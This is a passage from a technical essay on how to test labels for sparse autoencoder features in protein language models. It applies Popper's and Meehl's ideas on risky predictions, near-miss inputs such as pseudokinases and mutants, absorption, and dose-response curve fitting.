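Goodman's own answer was that we rightly prefer "green" to "grue" because people have long used "green" to make predictions, and nobody has used "grue" that way. This answer helps less with features than with emeralds. Biochemists use the word "kinase" because it helps them predict how enzymes behave, but ESM-2 learned from sequences, and its features need not follow biochemists' categories. A familiar word in a label is therefore no reason to expect the feature to keep matching it.

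Labels are subject to both kinds of underdetermination, usually at different stages. The competing kinase readings are an example of contrastive underdetermination, because several of them fit the same firings. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails, as with B2GFH1.

The contrastive problem is usually temporary. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories we can't tell apart today may become distinguishable later, because new instruments and background knowledge produce new observations. SAE researchers are unusually well placed to make such observations, because they can write a protein sequence that doesn't exist in nature, run the model on it and read every activation.

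A few ambiguities are permanent. If you double one feature's encoder weights and bias in a standard ReLU SAE and halve its decoder vector, its activation doubles on every input but the reconstruction stays the same. No experiment on the model can therefore show whether the true activation is 5 or 10. Simon and Zou used this freedom to rescale each feature so that its maximum in their Swiss-Prot sample is 1. The ambiguity is harmless as long as an interpretation relies on ratios or a stated scale rather than the raw size of an activation.

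The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that would later replace their own, even though the evidence they already had supported it. So even if new data eliminated six of the seven kinase readings, that would not prove the seventh, because the correct reading may be one that no one has thought of.

### Predictions that could easily have failed

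In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper realised that the theory could explain opposite actions equally well. According to the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who risks his life to save a child needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper contrasted this with Einstein's prediction that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. If the 1919 photographs had shown no displacement, Einstein's theory would have been in serious trouble.

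Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we didn't have the theory. A theory with more content rules out more outcomes, so testability comes in degrees.

A precisely worded claim can still fit any measurement. Duhem's example is the chemical law of multiple proportions, under which elements combine in amounts related by whole numbers. Any measured ratio is close to some ratio of whole numbers (1.3717 is 13,717 to 10,000), so the law on its own is testable only if the chemist limits how large the numbers may be. The feature label "associated with kinase function" has the same defect, because kinases have so many properties that one of them will probably match the feature's firings. The biologist has to name the property before testing the label.

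Meehl illustrated how predictions differ in risk with an imaginary theory of the weather. Nobody would be impressed if it correctly predicted some rain in April, or more rain in April than in May. A correct prediction of exactly seven rainy days might be luck. Correctly naming the seven days would be much harder to do by luck, because there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty. Predicting the rainfall on each of those days would be even more impressive.

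Most tests of labels check whether the feature fires more often on the concept than elsewhere. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, showed that such directional predictions become easier to confirm as the data improve. Two groups almost always differ a little on any measure, so with a large enough sample, a worthless theory that predicts only the direction of a difference will succeed about half the time. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school students, Meehl and David Lykken found statistically significant relationships between 91% of the pairs of 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking.

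Suppose a feature fires on 1% of residues outside kinases and 1.1% of residues inside them. In a sample of 10,000 kinase residues, it fires about 110 times, compared with 100 expected at the rate outside kinases. Random variation is about 10, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a sample of a million, it fires about 11,000 times, compared with 10,000 expected, and random variation is only about 100. The enrichment is now highly statistically significant, although the feature still does not fire on 98.9% of kinase residues.

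A numerical prediction, by contrast, becomes easier to refute with more data. If someone had predicted a firing rate of 1.2%, the small sample would not have refuted it, because 110 firings are within random variation of the expected 120. The large sample would have, because 11,000 firings are too far below the expected 12,000 for random variation to be a plausible explanation. Meehl (1990) used this to distinguish strong theories, which predict numbers and can be refuted by a significant deviation, from weak theories, which predict only a direction or an association.

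In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on a similar idea, that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed any errors in it. A feature's perfect score on 100 tyrosine kinases is poor evidence for the histidine reading, because the feature would probably have scored just as well if that reading were false.

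The biophysicist John Platt turned the same concern into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (1964). He advised scientists to list several hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one, run it, and repeat with those that remain. He called these crucial experiments, which Duhem had said were impossible in physics. Duhem was right that such an experiment can't prove the surviving hypothesis and that every exclusion depends on auxiliary assumptions. Platt's procedure is still useful, because a biologist who can reasonably discard four of seven hypotheses has made progress.

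### A worked comparison of two predictions

A biologist might read a feature as detecting tyrosine kinases specifically. From that reading, the biologist could predict that the feature fires on tyrosine kinases more often than expected by chance. A narrower prediction is that the feature's sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.90 on tyrosine kinases and below 0.05 on serine/threonine kinases. The probabilities in the first two rows of the table are illustrative, and the last two rows assume that the biologist initially gives the reading a probability of 0.20.

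| | Enriched above chance | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success if the reading is true | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of success under its rivals | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio after success | 1.06 | 12 |
| Likelihood ratio after failure | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the reading after success | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the reading after failure | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the reading is true, divided by its probability under the rival readings. For a successful narrow prediction, it is 0.60/0.05 = 12. The initial probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying these by 12 gives updated odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. A successful enrichment test multiplies the same initial odds by only 0.95/0.90 = 1.06, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.21. Matching one successful narrow prediction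 would take 46 successful enrichment tests, all independent. Tests on similar proteins wouldn't be independent, because the same rival reading could explain them all.

The narrow prediction is much more likely to fail. Its overall chance of success is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16, compared with 0.91 for enrichment. But an experimenter who is already 91% sure of a result learns little from testing it. Averaged over success and failure, the narrow test removes 0.21 bits of uncertainty about the reading, about fifty times as much as the 0.004 bits removed by the enrichment test. Meehl noted that Popper's followers and Bayesians agree on this point despite their other disputes, because Bayes' theorem also raises a theory's probability more when the observation it predicts was improbable beforehand.

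In this example, even a true reading fails the narrow test 40% of the time, because the range may be slightly off or an auxiliary assumption may be false. The biologist should look at the measured values as well as whether the test passed. A sensitivity of 0.75 on tyrosine kinases and 0.01 on the others would miss the range but leave the reading plausible, whereas 0.85 on both would count heavily against it.

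A narrow prediction is useful only if the rival readings predict something different. A sensitivity between 0.95 and 1 on tyrosine kinases is a narrow range, but most of the other kinase readings predict it too. The figure of 0.05 is also the biologist's judgement about the rivals she has considered, and it may be far too low if she has missed one.

### When precision is premature

Meehl raised the main objection in 1967, when he doubted that psychologists could escape his paradox without "unrealistic attempts at the premature construction of theories" that yield exact numbers. The same doubt applies to SAE features because no theory connects the label "tyrosine kinase" to a sensitivity of 0.85. The range may therefore be little more than a guess, and a result outside it may discredit a good idea.

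New concepts also change as people study them. Meehl called such concepts "open". Scientists know them through a list of imperfect indicators, and the meaning shifts slightly each time they revise the list. If researchers had required the first rough version of a concept to predict an exact number, they might have abandoned it before they understood it.

This is a good reason not to invent numbers, but it doesn't justify settling for "enriched above chance". In 1978 Meehl recommended intermediate kinds of prediction for fields that can't yet predict exact values, including rough ranges, orderings and the shape of a curve. For example, a biologist might predict how four groups of proteins rank by a feature's average activation. There are 24 possible orders, so if a rival reading implied nothing about the order, the prediction would hold by luck about 4% of the time, close to the 0.05 in the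 worked example. The biologist doesn't need a theory of activation sizes, but does need to choose groups that the rival readings would rank differently. Comparing kinases with proteins that bind no ATP wouldn't separate several of the kinase readings, because they would all rank kinases higher.

The biologist can also use data to choose a range. She can measure the feature on one set of proteins, without treating the result as a test, and use the values to choose a range for a different set. If the concept is still changing, she can revise the reading after a failure, as long as she tests the new version on proteins she did not use to revise it.

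## Testing a label on near-miss inputs

A near-miss input resembles the labelled concept but lacks the one property that is essential under a given reading of the label. For example, if a feature fires on any ATP pocket, it should not fire on a protein that has the kinase fold but can't bind ATP. Testing more ordinary kinases would not check this, because they have both the fold and the pocket.

Random inputs rarely expose a label that is too broad, as with the Nudix feature in the detection scoring example. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested GPT-4's labels for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL on sentences chosen to expose errors, including new ones written to fit each label. All the labels had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier test on top-activating and random passages. In the new test, the neurons fired on 64% of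 the inputs that fit their labels, and half of their firings fell on inputs that fit. The paper calls these figures precision and recall because it treats the label as the prediction and the firing as the truth, but for features they are usually called sensitivity and precision. These were early labels of single neurons, so the results can't be used to estimate the accuracy of current SAE labels, but later work still uses the method.

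### Building near-misses for the kinase label

To build a near-miss, a biologist picks the property that one reading treats as essential, then finds or makes an input that lacks it and keeps the properties the rival readings depend on. Evolution has already made many of these inputs for kinases. A pseudokinase has the kinase fold but, as *Black Sheep* explains, lacks at least one of three residues that normally make the reaction possible:

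- the lysine in the VAIK motif, which positions ATP's phosphate;
- the aspartate in the His-Arg-Asp (HRD) motif of the catalytic loop, which is crucial for transferring the phosphate;
- the aspartate in the DFG motif, which binds magnesium.

According to *Nucleotide-binding mechanisms in pseudokinases*, about 10% of the 518 human protein kinases lack at least one of them.

A protein that lacks a residue may still have the function associated with it, so the biologist should choose pseudokinases based on laboratory measurements. *p190RhoGAP proteins contain pseudoGTPase domains* lists VRK3 and ROR2 as not binding ATP or similar molecules, although it cautions that unusual binding is hard to exclude. STRADα and MLKL bind ATP or a similar molecule but don't catalyse reactions. WNK1 and CASK still work as enzymes, so it is not an error for a "kinase" feature to fire on WNK1.

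The table applies five near-miss inputs to the readings of the kinase label that concern where the feature fires. It also includes two other readings, that the feature responds to the sequence His-Arg-Asp in any protein and that it responds only to working kinases.

| Near-miss | Firing counts against | Silence counts against |
|---|---|---|
| ROR2, a relative of the tyrosine kinases that binds no ATP | Any ATP pocket | Whole kinase fold; tyrosine kinases only |
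| HSP90, which binds ATP but has a different fold | Catalytic-loop histidine; whole kinase fold; tyrosine kinases only | Any ATP pocket |
| A protein that contains His-Arg-Asp by chance, has another fold and binds no ATP | Catalytic-loop histidine; any ATP pocket; whole kinase fold; tyrosine kinases only | The letters His-Arg-Asp anywhere |
| A tyrosine kinase with the catalytic-loop histidine swapped for tyrosine | Catalytic-loop histidine; the letters His-Arg-Asp anywhere | Any ATP pocket; whole kinase fold; tyrosine kinases only |
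| A tyrosine kinase with the catalytic aspartate swapped for asparagine | Working kinases only; the letters His-Arg-Asp anywhere | Catalytic-loop histidine; any ATP pocket; whole kinase fold; tyrosine kinases only |

Proteins that contain His-Arg-Asp by chance are easy to find. Histidine makes up about 2.5% of residues, and arginine and aspartate about 5.5% each, so the three occur in a row by chance roughly once in 13,000 residues.

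A natural near-miss such as ROR2 differs from a typical tyrosine kinase at many positions besides the ones that affect ATP binding, and any of these differences could stop a feature from activating. Using several unrelated pseudokinases reduces this problem, since they are unlikely to share the same irrelevant differences. A single-residue mutant avoids it because every other residue stays the same. Biochemists routinely make kinase mutants that lack one of the three catalytic residues, and they have measured the loss of activity in many of them.

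The same approach works for other labels. Testing a feature labelled "prophage", meaning viral DNA inside a bacterial genome, requires near-misses such as mobile DNA that doesn't come from a virus.

### Cues that accompany a concept

Near-miss inputs have already overturned many feature labels in language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that other researchers would have labelled "reasoning". In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. Worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "let", which could explain the difference, so the team inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90%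 of the features, depending on the combination.

That range includes increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations, using the most effective of several insertion methods. For the main models, 23% to 66% of the features had a large increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which more fairly measures how many depend heavily on a few words.

Ma and colleagues then had a language model look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed. The model wrote text without reasoning to make each feature fire, and paraphrased reasoning to keep it from firing. It succeeded for all 248. But it had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind, so even a fairly reliable feature might have failed. The result is strong evidence that none of the 248 fires on all reasoning and nothing else, but it doesn't measure how often they wrongly fire or fail to fire on ordinary text.

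They also give a reason to expect features that track cues. Suppose reasoning adds two things of equal size to the model's vector: a cue that always points in the same direction, and the content of the argument, which varies across 100 directions. The cue has a size of 1 in its one direction, while the content has a typical size of only 0.1 in each of its 100. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every activation leaves the cue at 0.8 but sets about 95% of the content's activations to zero. This is a simplified model of an SAE with an ideal dictionary. The same thing could happen in proteins, where an amino acid's identity is a constant cue and its biological role depends on varied surroundings.

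### Separate tests for the residue and its context

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested these two parts of a label separately in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 is an open-source model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Their SAE has 2,048 features, up to 256 of which are active at each residue. They ran it on 196,175 residues from Swiss-Prot and counted a feature as firing when it reached 60% of its maximum activation.

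They drew 150 features that fire fairly rarely and ran an odd-one-out test on the 141 that passed a basic screen. In each trial, they showed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 five 33-residue stretches with certain residues highlighted. Four came from places where the feature fired, and one, the intruder, came from a place where a different feature fired. A feature passed if the model picked the intruder in at least half of that feature's trials, whereas guessing would be right a fifth of the time. Seventeen features passed.

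A separate request to the same model produced a one-sentence description of each feature. Jedryszek and Crook split the descriptions by hand into a residue claim and a context claim, and chose the annotation to test each claim before computing any results. For example, "HRD-motif catalytic His" contains the residue claim that the feature fires on histidines and the context claim that those histidines are in HRD motifs.

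All 17 residue claims held. The named residues were 6 to 85 times as common among firings as in the whole dataset. This test was easy because the model that wrote the descriptions was given the highlighted residues. Only 11 of the 16 descriptions that named a context passed the context test.

The context test used a residue-matched background of histidines. The HRD feature fired 17 times, always on a histidine, and 9 of these (53%) were in an HRD motif. Of the roughly 4,940 histidines in the dataset, 23 (0.47%) are in such a motif. Dividing the first share by the second gives an enrichment of 114. Compared with all 196,175 residues, the enrichment would have been 4,516, but most of that would only reflect the fact that the feature fires on histidines.

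| Description | Enrichment over all residues | Enrichment over the same amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 4,516 | 114 |
| Zinc-binding histidine or cysteine (four features) | 23 to 79 | 6 to 13 |
| Isolated cysteine | 68.5 | 1.28 |
| Glycine in loops | 1.85 | 1.13 |

The cysteine feature would have looked like an excellent detector of its context, but the cysteines it activates on are only 28% more likely to be isolated than cysteines in general. This claim and the glycine claim both count among the 11 successes because the rule required only that the confidence interval for enrichment lie above 1. Meehl's complaint about directional predictions applies here. Both claims would have failed if the rule had required an enrichment of at least 2.

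Not all five failures are refutations. One description placed prolines at "structural boundaries", but the feature fires on 86.5% of all prolines, so no context could be enriched by more than a factor of 1/0.865 = 1.16. The description is plainly wrong as a restriction on which prolines activate the feature. Two other descriptions, about tyrosine and glutamate, had only four and seven firings in the named context, which are too few to decide whether they are right.

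The descriptions also drew on Swiss-Prot annotations, so a test against Swiss-Prot is less independent. When Jedryszek and Crook removed the proteins shown to the model that wrote the descriptions, no verdict changed. A stricter check removed every protein from which they had taken an example for a feature. This left the HRD feature with two firings, neither in an HRD motif. Two firings are too few to refute the label, but the 114-fold enrichment has not yet been confirmed on fresh proteins.

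### The 14 missed HRD motifs

The HRD feature found 9 of the 23 His-Arg-Asp motifs, a sensitivity of 39% if every motif counts as a target. But the 23 include any motifs outside kinases, and at typical frequencies of arginine and aspartate, about 15 of the 4,940 histidines would start such a sequence by chance. The feature may therefore have found nearly every kinase in the dataset and correctly ignored the near-misses, in which case the label is better than the sensitivity suggests, or it may have missed several kinases. Looking up the 14 proteins that contain the other motifs would show which is true.

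The eight firings outside the motif, all in proteins with no HRD motif, are worth the same check. They could be errors or could be on catalytic loops with an altered motif. *miRNA863-3p sequentially targets negative immune regulator ARLPKs and positive regulator SERRATE*, for example, describes two plant pseudokinases with His-Gly-Asn in place of HRD.

### A judge that compared amino acids

The odd-one-out test was meant to find features with a recognisable pattern, including structural and functional ones. Jedryszek and Crook compared the judge with a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. Over 5,640 trials, the rule picked the intruder 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%. The rule would have passed 16 of the 17 features that the judge passed.

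In 150 trials, the intruder happened to be a near-miss because it shared its most common highlighted amino acid with the other four stretches. The judge picked it only 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% in the other trials for the same features. The judge was instructed to consider amino-acid identity first, which probably lowered its accuracy further. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matching intruders on amino acid when the label concerns context. Without such matching, a high score is compatible with the feature simply firing on some histidines, even if its label also mentions catalysis.

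### Functional features that did not recur

Jedryszek and Crook also compared their SAE with two others trained on the same data from different random starting points. They scored each feature by how closely its decoder direction matched those of its counterparts, where 1 is a perfect match. The four zinc features and the HRD feature scored between 0.21 and 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.5. The best detectors of amino-acid identity recurred in both other SAEs 56% of the time, compared with 15% for the best detectors of Swiss-Prot functional annotations.

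The other SAEs might have represented the same motifs with different combinations of features. To check, Jedryszek and Crook compared groups of up to eight features that fire together, but the overlap for the five functional features was only 0.13, against 0.36 for amino-acid detectors. Five features from one layer of one model are too few for a general conclusion, but a lab that retrains its SAE can't assume that a tested feature will reappear under a new number. It can keep the near-miss proteins and test the new SAE's features on them.

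The HRD feature is unstable but unlikely to be an accident, because a random set of 17 histidines would almost never include nine in HRD motifs. It may be one of several ways to divide up information that Boltz-1 encodes.

### Rare concepts and false firings

A feature can perform well on a set of near-misses and still be useless for searching a genome. Suppose a feature detects HRD motifs with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. In the Boltz-1 dataset it would find 22 of the 23 motifs. It would also fire on 1% of the other 196,152 residues, which is about 1,960 false firings. Its precision is

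22 / (22 + 1,960) = 0.011

so only about 1% of its firings would be correct. To bring the precision up to 50%, false firings would have to fall to 22, which requires a specificity of 99.989%. The actual HRD feature, with eight firings outside the motif, has a specificity of 99.996%. That explains how its precision can be 53% although it finds fewer than half of the motifs.

A small test can't establish a specificity that high. If a feature doesn't fire on any of n negatives, we can be 95% confident only that its false-firing rate is below about 3/n. Not firing on a hundred negatives is still consistent with a rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.011% takes about 27,000 negatives. Running a model on that many residues takes little compute, but residues from the same protein are not independent, so they should come from many proteins.

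The rate also depends on which negatives the tester uses. If the feature in the example fired only on histidines, including 1% of those outside the motif, it would make about 49 false firings and have a precision of 31%. Testers choose near-misses to be hard, so specificity will usually be lower on them than on random residues. A feature that fires on 40% of near-misses may still be useful if a genome contains only 20 of them, because that adds eight false firings. Testers can use near-misses to learn what kind of mistake a feature makes, but they need a large random sample to estimate how many to expect.

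### Silence on true cases

Near-miss inputs test whether a feature fires when the property named by its label is absent. The feature may also fail to fire when the property is present, which is harder to notice because people usually read only the examples that activate it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often features fail to fire on passages similar to those that activate them. They used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 passages on which the feature fired and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the fraction of these new passages on which it fired. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in automated tests, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

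Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, but less than a 0.2% chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so the low scores of the 23 are more secure. The new passages could also have been poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples, and had people compare them with the feature's usual examples without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the usual examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

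Their method never uses the label, which matters because texts written from a label often fail to activate the feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts from the default labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. These texts activated the feature only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and layer. One feature had a label about coding syntax and web development, but its activation was zero on a text about HTML and 135.5 on a text about the programming language Dart. If texts written from the label rarely activate a feature but imitations of real examples often do, this suggests that the label is too broad. If both rarely activate it, the feature itself responds inconsistently.

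### Absorption

One cause of patchy features is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in another Gemma 2 2B SAE that detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

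The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the letter and one for the word. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the sum just as well with one activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they examined, and varying the size and sparsity did not eliminate it.

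A general protein-kinase feature could be silent on tyrosine kinases because other features carry the general kinase direction there. The same firings would occur if the feature detected only serine/threonine kinases, but then there would be no reason to expect other features to do so. A biologist can therefore check which features fire strongly on tyrosine kinases and whether their decoder directions overlap with that of the kinase feature. In a TopK SAE, she can also check the kinase feature's score before the smaller scores are set to zero.

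Sparsity can also merge related concepts into one feature. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyses a simple case with a fixed charge of λ for each active feature. If k related concepts are present, separate features reconstruct them exactly at a cost of kλ. One shared feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², where α measures how far each concept differs from what they have in common. The shared feature is cheaper when

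λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two concepts, the threshold falls from 0.5 at α = 0.5 to 0.02 at α = 0.1, so close relatives merge first. In SAEs for the language model Pythia-160m, the separation between general and specific words followed the predicted order, including in word families that Zhang had held back for testing. If two kinase subfamilies are similar enough, a feature may fire on both because the SAE never separated them, even if the model does separate them.

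### Negatives from similar features

Inventing near-misses by hand is slow, and a biologist can only test properties she has thought of. The other features in the same SAE are a source of negatives that doesn't depend on her imagination. McCann's discrimination score for a feature f works as follows:

1. Find the k features whose firings overlap most with those of f. The overlap is the number of inputs on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
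2. For each neighbour g, collect pairs of inputs: t⁺, on which f fires and g doesn't, and t⁻, on which g fires and f doesn't.
3. Give a judge the label of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each input.
4. Count how often the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability.

In symbols, with J for the judge's probability,

S(f) = (1/k) Σ P[J(t⁺, label of f) > J(t⁻, label of f)]

where the sum runs over the k neighbours. A label that fits f and its neighbours equally well scores about 0.5, and one that always tells them apart scores 1. For a feature that fires only on Nudix enzymes, the wider label "magnesium-dependent enzymes that act on phosphates" would score about 0.5 against a neighbour that fires on another family of such enzymes, while "Nudix enzymes" would score close to 1.

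Scoring a feature against eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, takes 64 judgements, so scoring all 16,384 features of the ESMC SAE takes about a million. McCann has proposed the score but not yet run it with a judge. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses a similar method, but takes its negatives from sentences with a similar meaning instead of from particular features.

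The score can't be computed for two features when one fires only on inputs that also activate the other. For example, if a TonB-receptor feature fires only on proteins that also activate a general barrel feature, step 2 finds no pairs because no protein activates the first feature without the second. These are often the comparisons that would show whether a label is too broad. A score of 0.5 may also result from the judge's limitations rather than the label, as it would if the judge saw only amino acids. Testing the judge on a few pairs of features with well-established labels would help distinguish these two causes.

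### Inputs unlike the training data

Biological models learn from natural sequences, so an artificial near-miss may be unlike anything in their training data. If a feature fires on a mutant, the label may be wrong, or the model's response to such an unusual input may be no evidence of how it responds to natural proteins.

A feature in a ReLU SAE fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in the model's vector space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, distinguish between separating a concept from the rest of the data and fitting the concept's shape in the whole space. A feature can separate kinases perfectly from all other natural proteins and still fire across large regions that contain no natural proteins. An artificial protein in one of these regions will activate the feature whether or not it is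 a kinase, even though the label "kinase" is right for every natural protein.

There is some evidence that feature activations stay meaningful on single-residue mutants. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports a link between lower activations and lost function, which would be unlikely if one substitution were enough to make activations meaningless. But the link is an average over many mutants, and it is little evidence that activations stay meaningful on shuffled sequences or proteins stitched together from unrelated parts.

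A biologist can check for the problem with controls. If swapping the catalytic-loop histidine stops the feature from activating, she should make comparable swaps at positions that don't matter under any of the readings. If those stop it too, the effect isn't specific to the histidine. She can also compare the SAE's reconstruction error on the mutant with its usual error. A much larger error means the features describe the mutant's vector poorly. She can then check the mutant's result against protein kinase A, which naturally has a tyrosine in place of the histidine.

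Even a mutant that the model handles well can give an ambiguous result. ESM-2 learned to predict hidden residues from their surroundings, so its vector at the altered position may still encode that a histidine belongs there. A feature that keeps firing on the mutant could therefore mark the site where a catalytic histidine is expected, even though it doesn't depend on the histidine being present.

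How much a feature's errors on artificial inputs matter depends on what the feature is used for. A feature that misfires on proteins no organism makes can still be useful for searching sequenced genomes for new kinases, but it would be unusable for screening designed enzymes.

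## Measuring how activation changes with dose

A near-miss test shows whether a feature fires, but under two readings of the kinase label, how strongly it fires is proportional to either conservation or affinity for ATP. A biologist can test these readings by varying one property in steps and plotting the activation against it, as pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its dose in a dose-response curve. For a feature, the dose is the measured value of an input property, such as an enzyme's affinity or a protein's melting temperature.

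### What an activation can measure

Suppose a feature activates at 0.4 on one protein and 0.8 on another. The second protein may have more of the labelled property, or it may resemble the typical case more closely. The model may assign a higher probability to the property being present. Or the difference may mean nothing, because only the presence of the property matters.

Amount and resemblance are hard to tell apart because of how the encoder works. Before ReLU, a feature's score is

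s = w · (x − b) + c = ‖w‖ ‖x − b‖ cos θ + c

where w is the feature's row of W and θ is the angle between w and the centred vector x − b. The score rises if the vector gets longer, as it might when the model encodes a larger amount. It also rises if the vector turns towards the feature's direction, which suggests a closer match to a template. Doubling the length has the same effect on the score as doubling the cosine, so the activation alone can't reveal which one changed. Anyone with access to the model can compute the two factors separately.

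Adams and colleagues describe a feature that activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, bacterial enzymes that break down penicillin, and only marginally on similar structures in other protein families. The structures' resemblance to that helix explains the difference better than the amount of beta-lactamase present, since the other proteins contain none.

In some language models, the natural interpretation of activation is confidence. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a model that counts characters and represents the count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. The nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate, and the length of the vector's projection into the subspace gives its confidence. A biologist who suspects that a protein feature measures confidence could hide some of the surrounding residues from the model. This doesn't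 change the real enzyme's affinity, so a fall in activation would be evidence against interpreting activation as affinity.

Many labels indicate only whether a concept is present. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That definition gives no meaning to the difference between activations of 0.4 and 0.8.

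### Fitting a step, a line and a saturating curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a dose that someone has measured without using the model or the SAE.
2. Build a series of inputs that covers a wide range of doses, with several inputs at each dose and as few other differences as possible.
3. Run the model and record the activation at positions chosen in advance.
4. Fit three curves to part of the data.
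5. Compare their errors on the rest.

With d for the dose and a for the activation, the curves are

step: a(d) = L if d < T, and H if d ≥ T

line: a(d) = L + md

Hill: a(d) = L + (H − L) dⁿ / (Kⁿ + dⁿ)

L and H are the low and high levels, T is the step's threshold, and m is the line's slope. The Hill curve, which biochemists use to describe binding, rises and then levels off. K is the dose at which it has risen halfway, and n sets its steepness. Taking the curve from 10% to 90% of its rise requires multiplying the dose by 81^(1/n), which is 81 for n = 1 and 3 for n = 4.

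With a very large n, the Hill curve is practically a step. With n = 1 and doses far below K, it is practically a line. It will therefore fit the data used for fitting about as well as either rival, whatever the truth is, and for this reason the comparison needs M held-out inputs and their mean squared error:

E = (1/M) Σ (aⱼ − a(dⱼ))²

The held-out inputs should come from different proteins than those used to fit the curve. Mutants of one kinase share nearly all their residues, so under a random split a curve could score well by fitting that kinase's peculiarities. The series also needs doses on both sides of K, or a line will be indistinguishable from a curve that has yet to level off.

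### An invented series for ATP affinity

All the numbers in this example are invented. Biochemists measure how tightly an enzyme holds ATP by its dissociation constant, the concentration of ATP at which half the enzyme molecules hold one. A lower constant means tighter binding, and the affinity is d = 1/constant. Three readings of the kinase label predict different curves:

- If the feature fires on any protein with a dissociation constant below 3 mM (millimolar), the curve is a step.
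- If its activation is proportional to binding energy, which increases by the same amount with each tenfold increase in affinity, the curve is a straight line against the logarithm of d.
- If its activation is proportional to the share of enzyme molecules that would hold ATP at a concentration of 1 mM, the curve is a Hill curve with n = 1 and K = 1 per mM.

The biologist fits the curves to mutants of one kinase, then measures the average activation of mutants of a second kinase at the same affinities.

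| Dissociation constant (mM) | Step | Line | Hill | Second kinase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The typical error (the square root of E) is 0.20 for the step, 0.07 for the line and 0.02 for the Hill curve, so the data favour the Hill curve. Comparing only the weakest and tightest binders would not have distinguished the three curves, because they all start near 0 and end near 0.80.

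Comparing activation at the 10 and 0.1 mM doses can distinguish the line from the Hill curve. Activation should rise by 0.40 between these doses under the line and by 0.65 under the Hill curve. If the activations of mutants with equal affinity have a standard deviation of 0.1, three mutants at each dose are enough to make the 0.25 difference between the predicted rises about three times its standard error.

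The biologist also has to state whether the dose scale is linear or logarithmic. The line in this example is straight only when activation is plotted against the logarithm of affinity. It bends and flattens when plotted against affinity itself, which looks much like saturation.

### Separating conservation from affinity

Suppose that natural kinases with well-conserved pockets also tend to bind ATP more tightly. A feature that tracks conservation will then produce a rising curve against affinity. The biologist could fit both doses at once:

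a = α + β₁ × affinity + β₂ × conservation

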